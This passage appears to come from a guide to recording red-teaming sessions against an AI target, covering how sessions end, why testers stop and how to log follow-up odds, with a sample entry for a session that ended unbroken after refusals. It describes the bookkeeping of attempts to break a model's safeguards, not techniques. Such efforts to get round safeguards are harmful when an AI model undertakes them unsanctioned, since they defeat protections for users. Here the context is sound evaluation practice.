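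| How the session ended: break, task finished, limit, tester quit, agent quit, ban or crash | Choosing which endings to treat as censored |
| Reason for stopping, and the recent signs of progress or refusal | Estimating the chance of continuing |
| Odds of continuing or of follow-up, if chance decided | Using exact weights |

The tester should record why a session stopped as soon as it ends, before anyone knows the result of a follow-up. If the target later breaks, the tester can easily misremember it as having looked promising. A short list of reasons is easier to analyse than free text, but "no progress" and "out of time" need separate entries even when both apply, because only the first suggests that the target was hard.

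The table of ten sessions records only "5" and "stopped unbroken" for session 6. A full entry might read: "5 hours and 140 queries, no suspected breaks, budget of 10 hours set in advance, tester quit, no progress, last 20 replies all refusals, one-in-five chance of follow-up, not selected."
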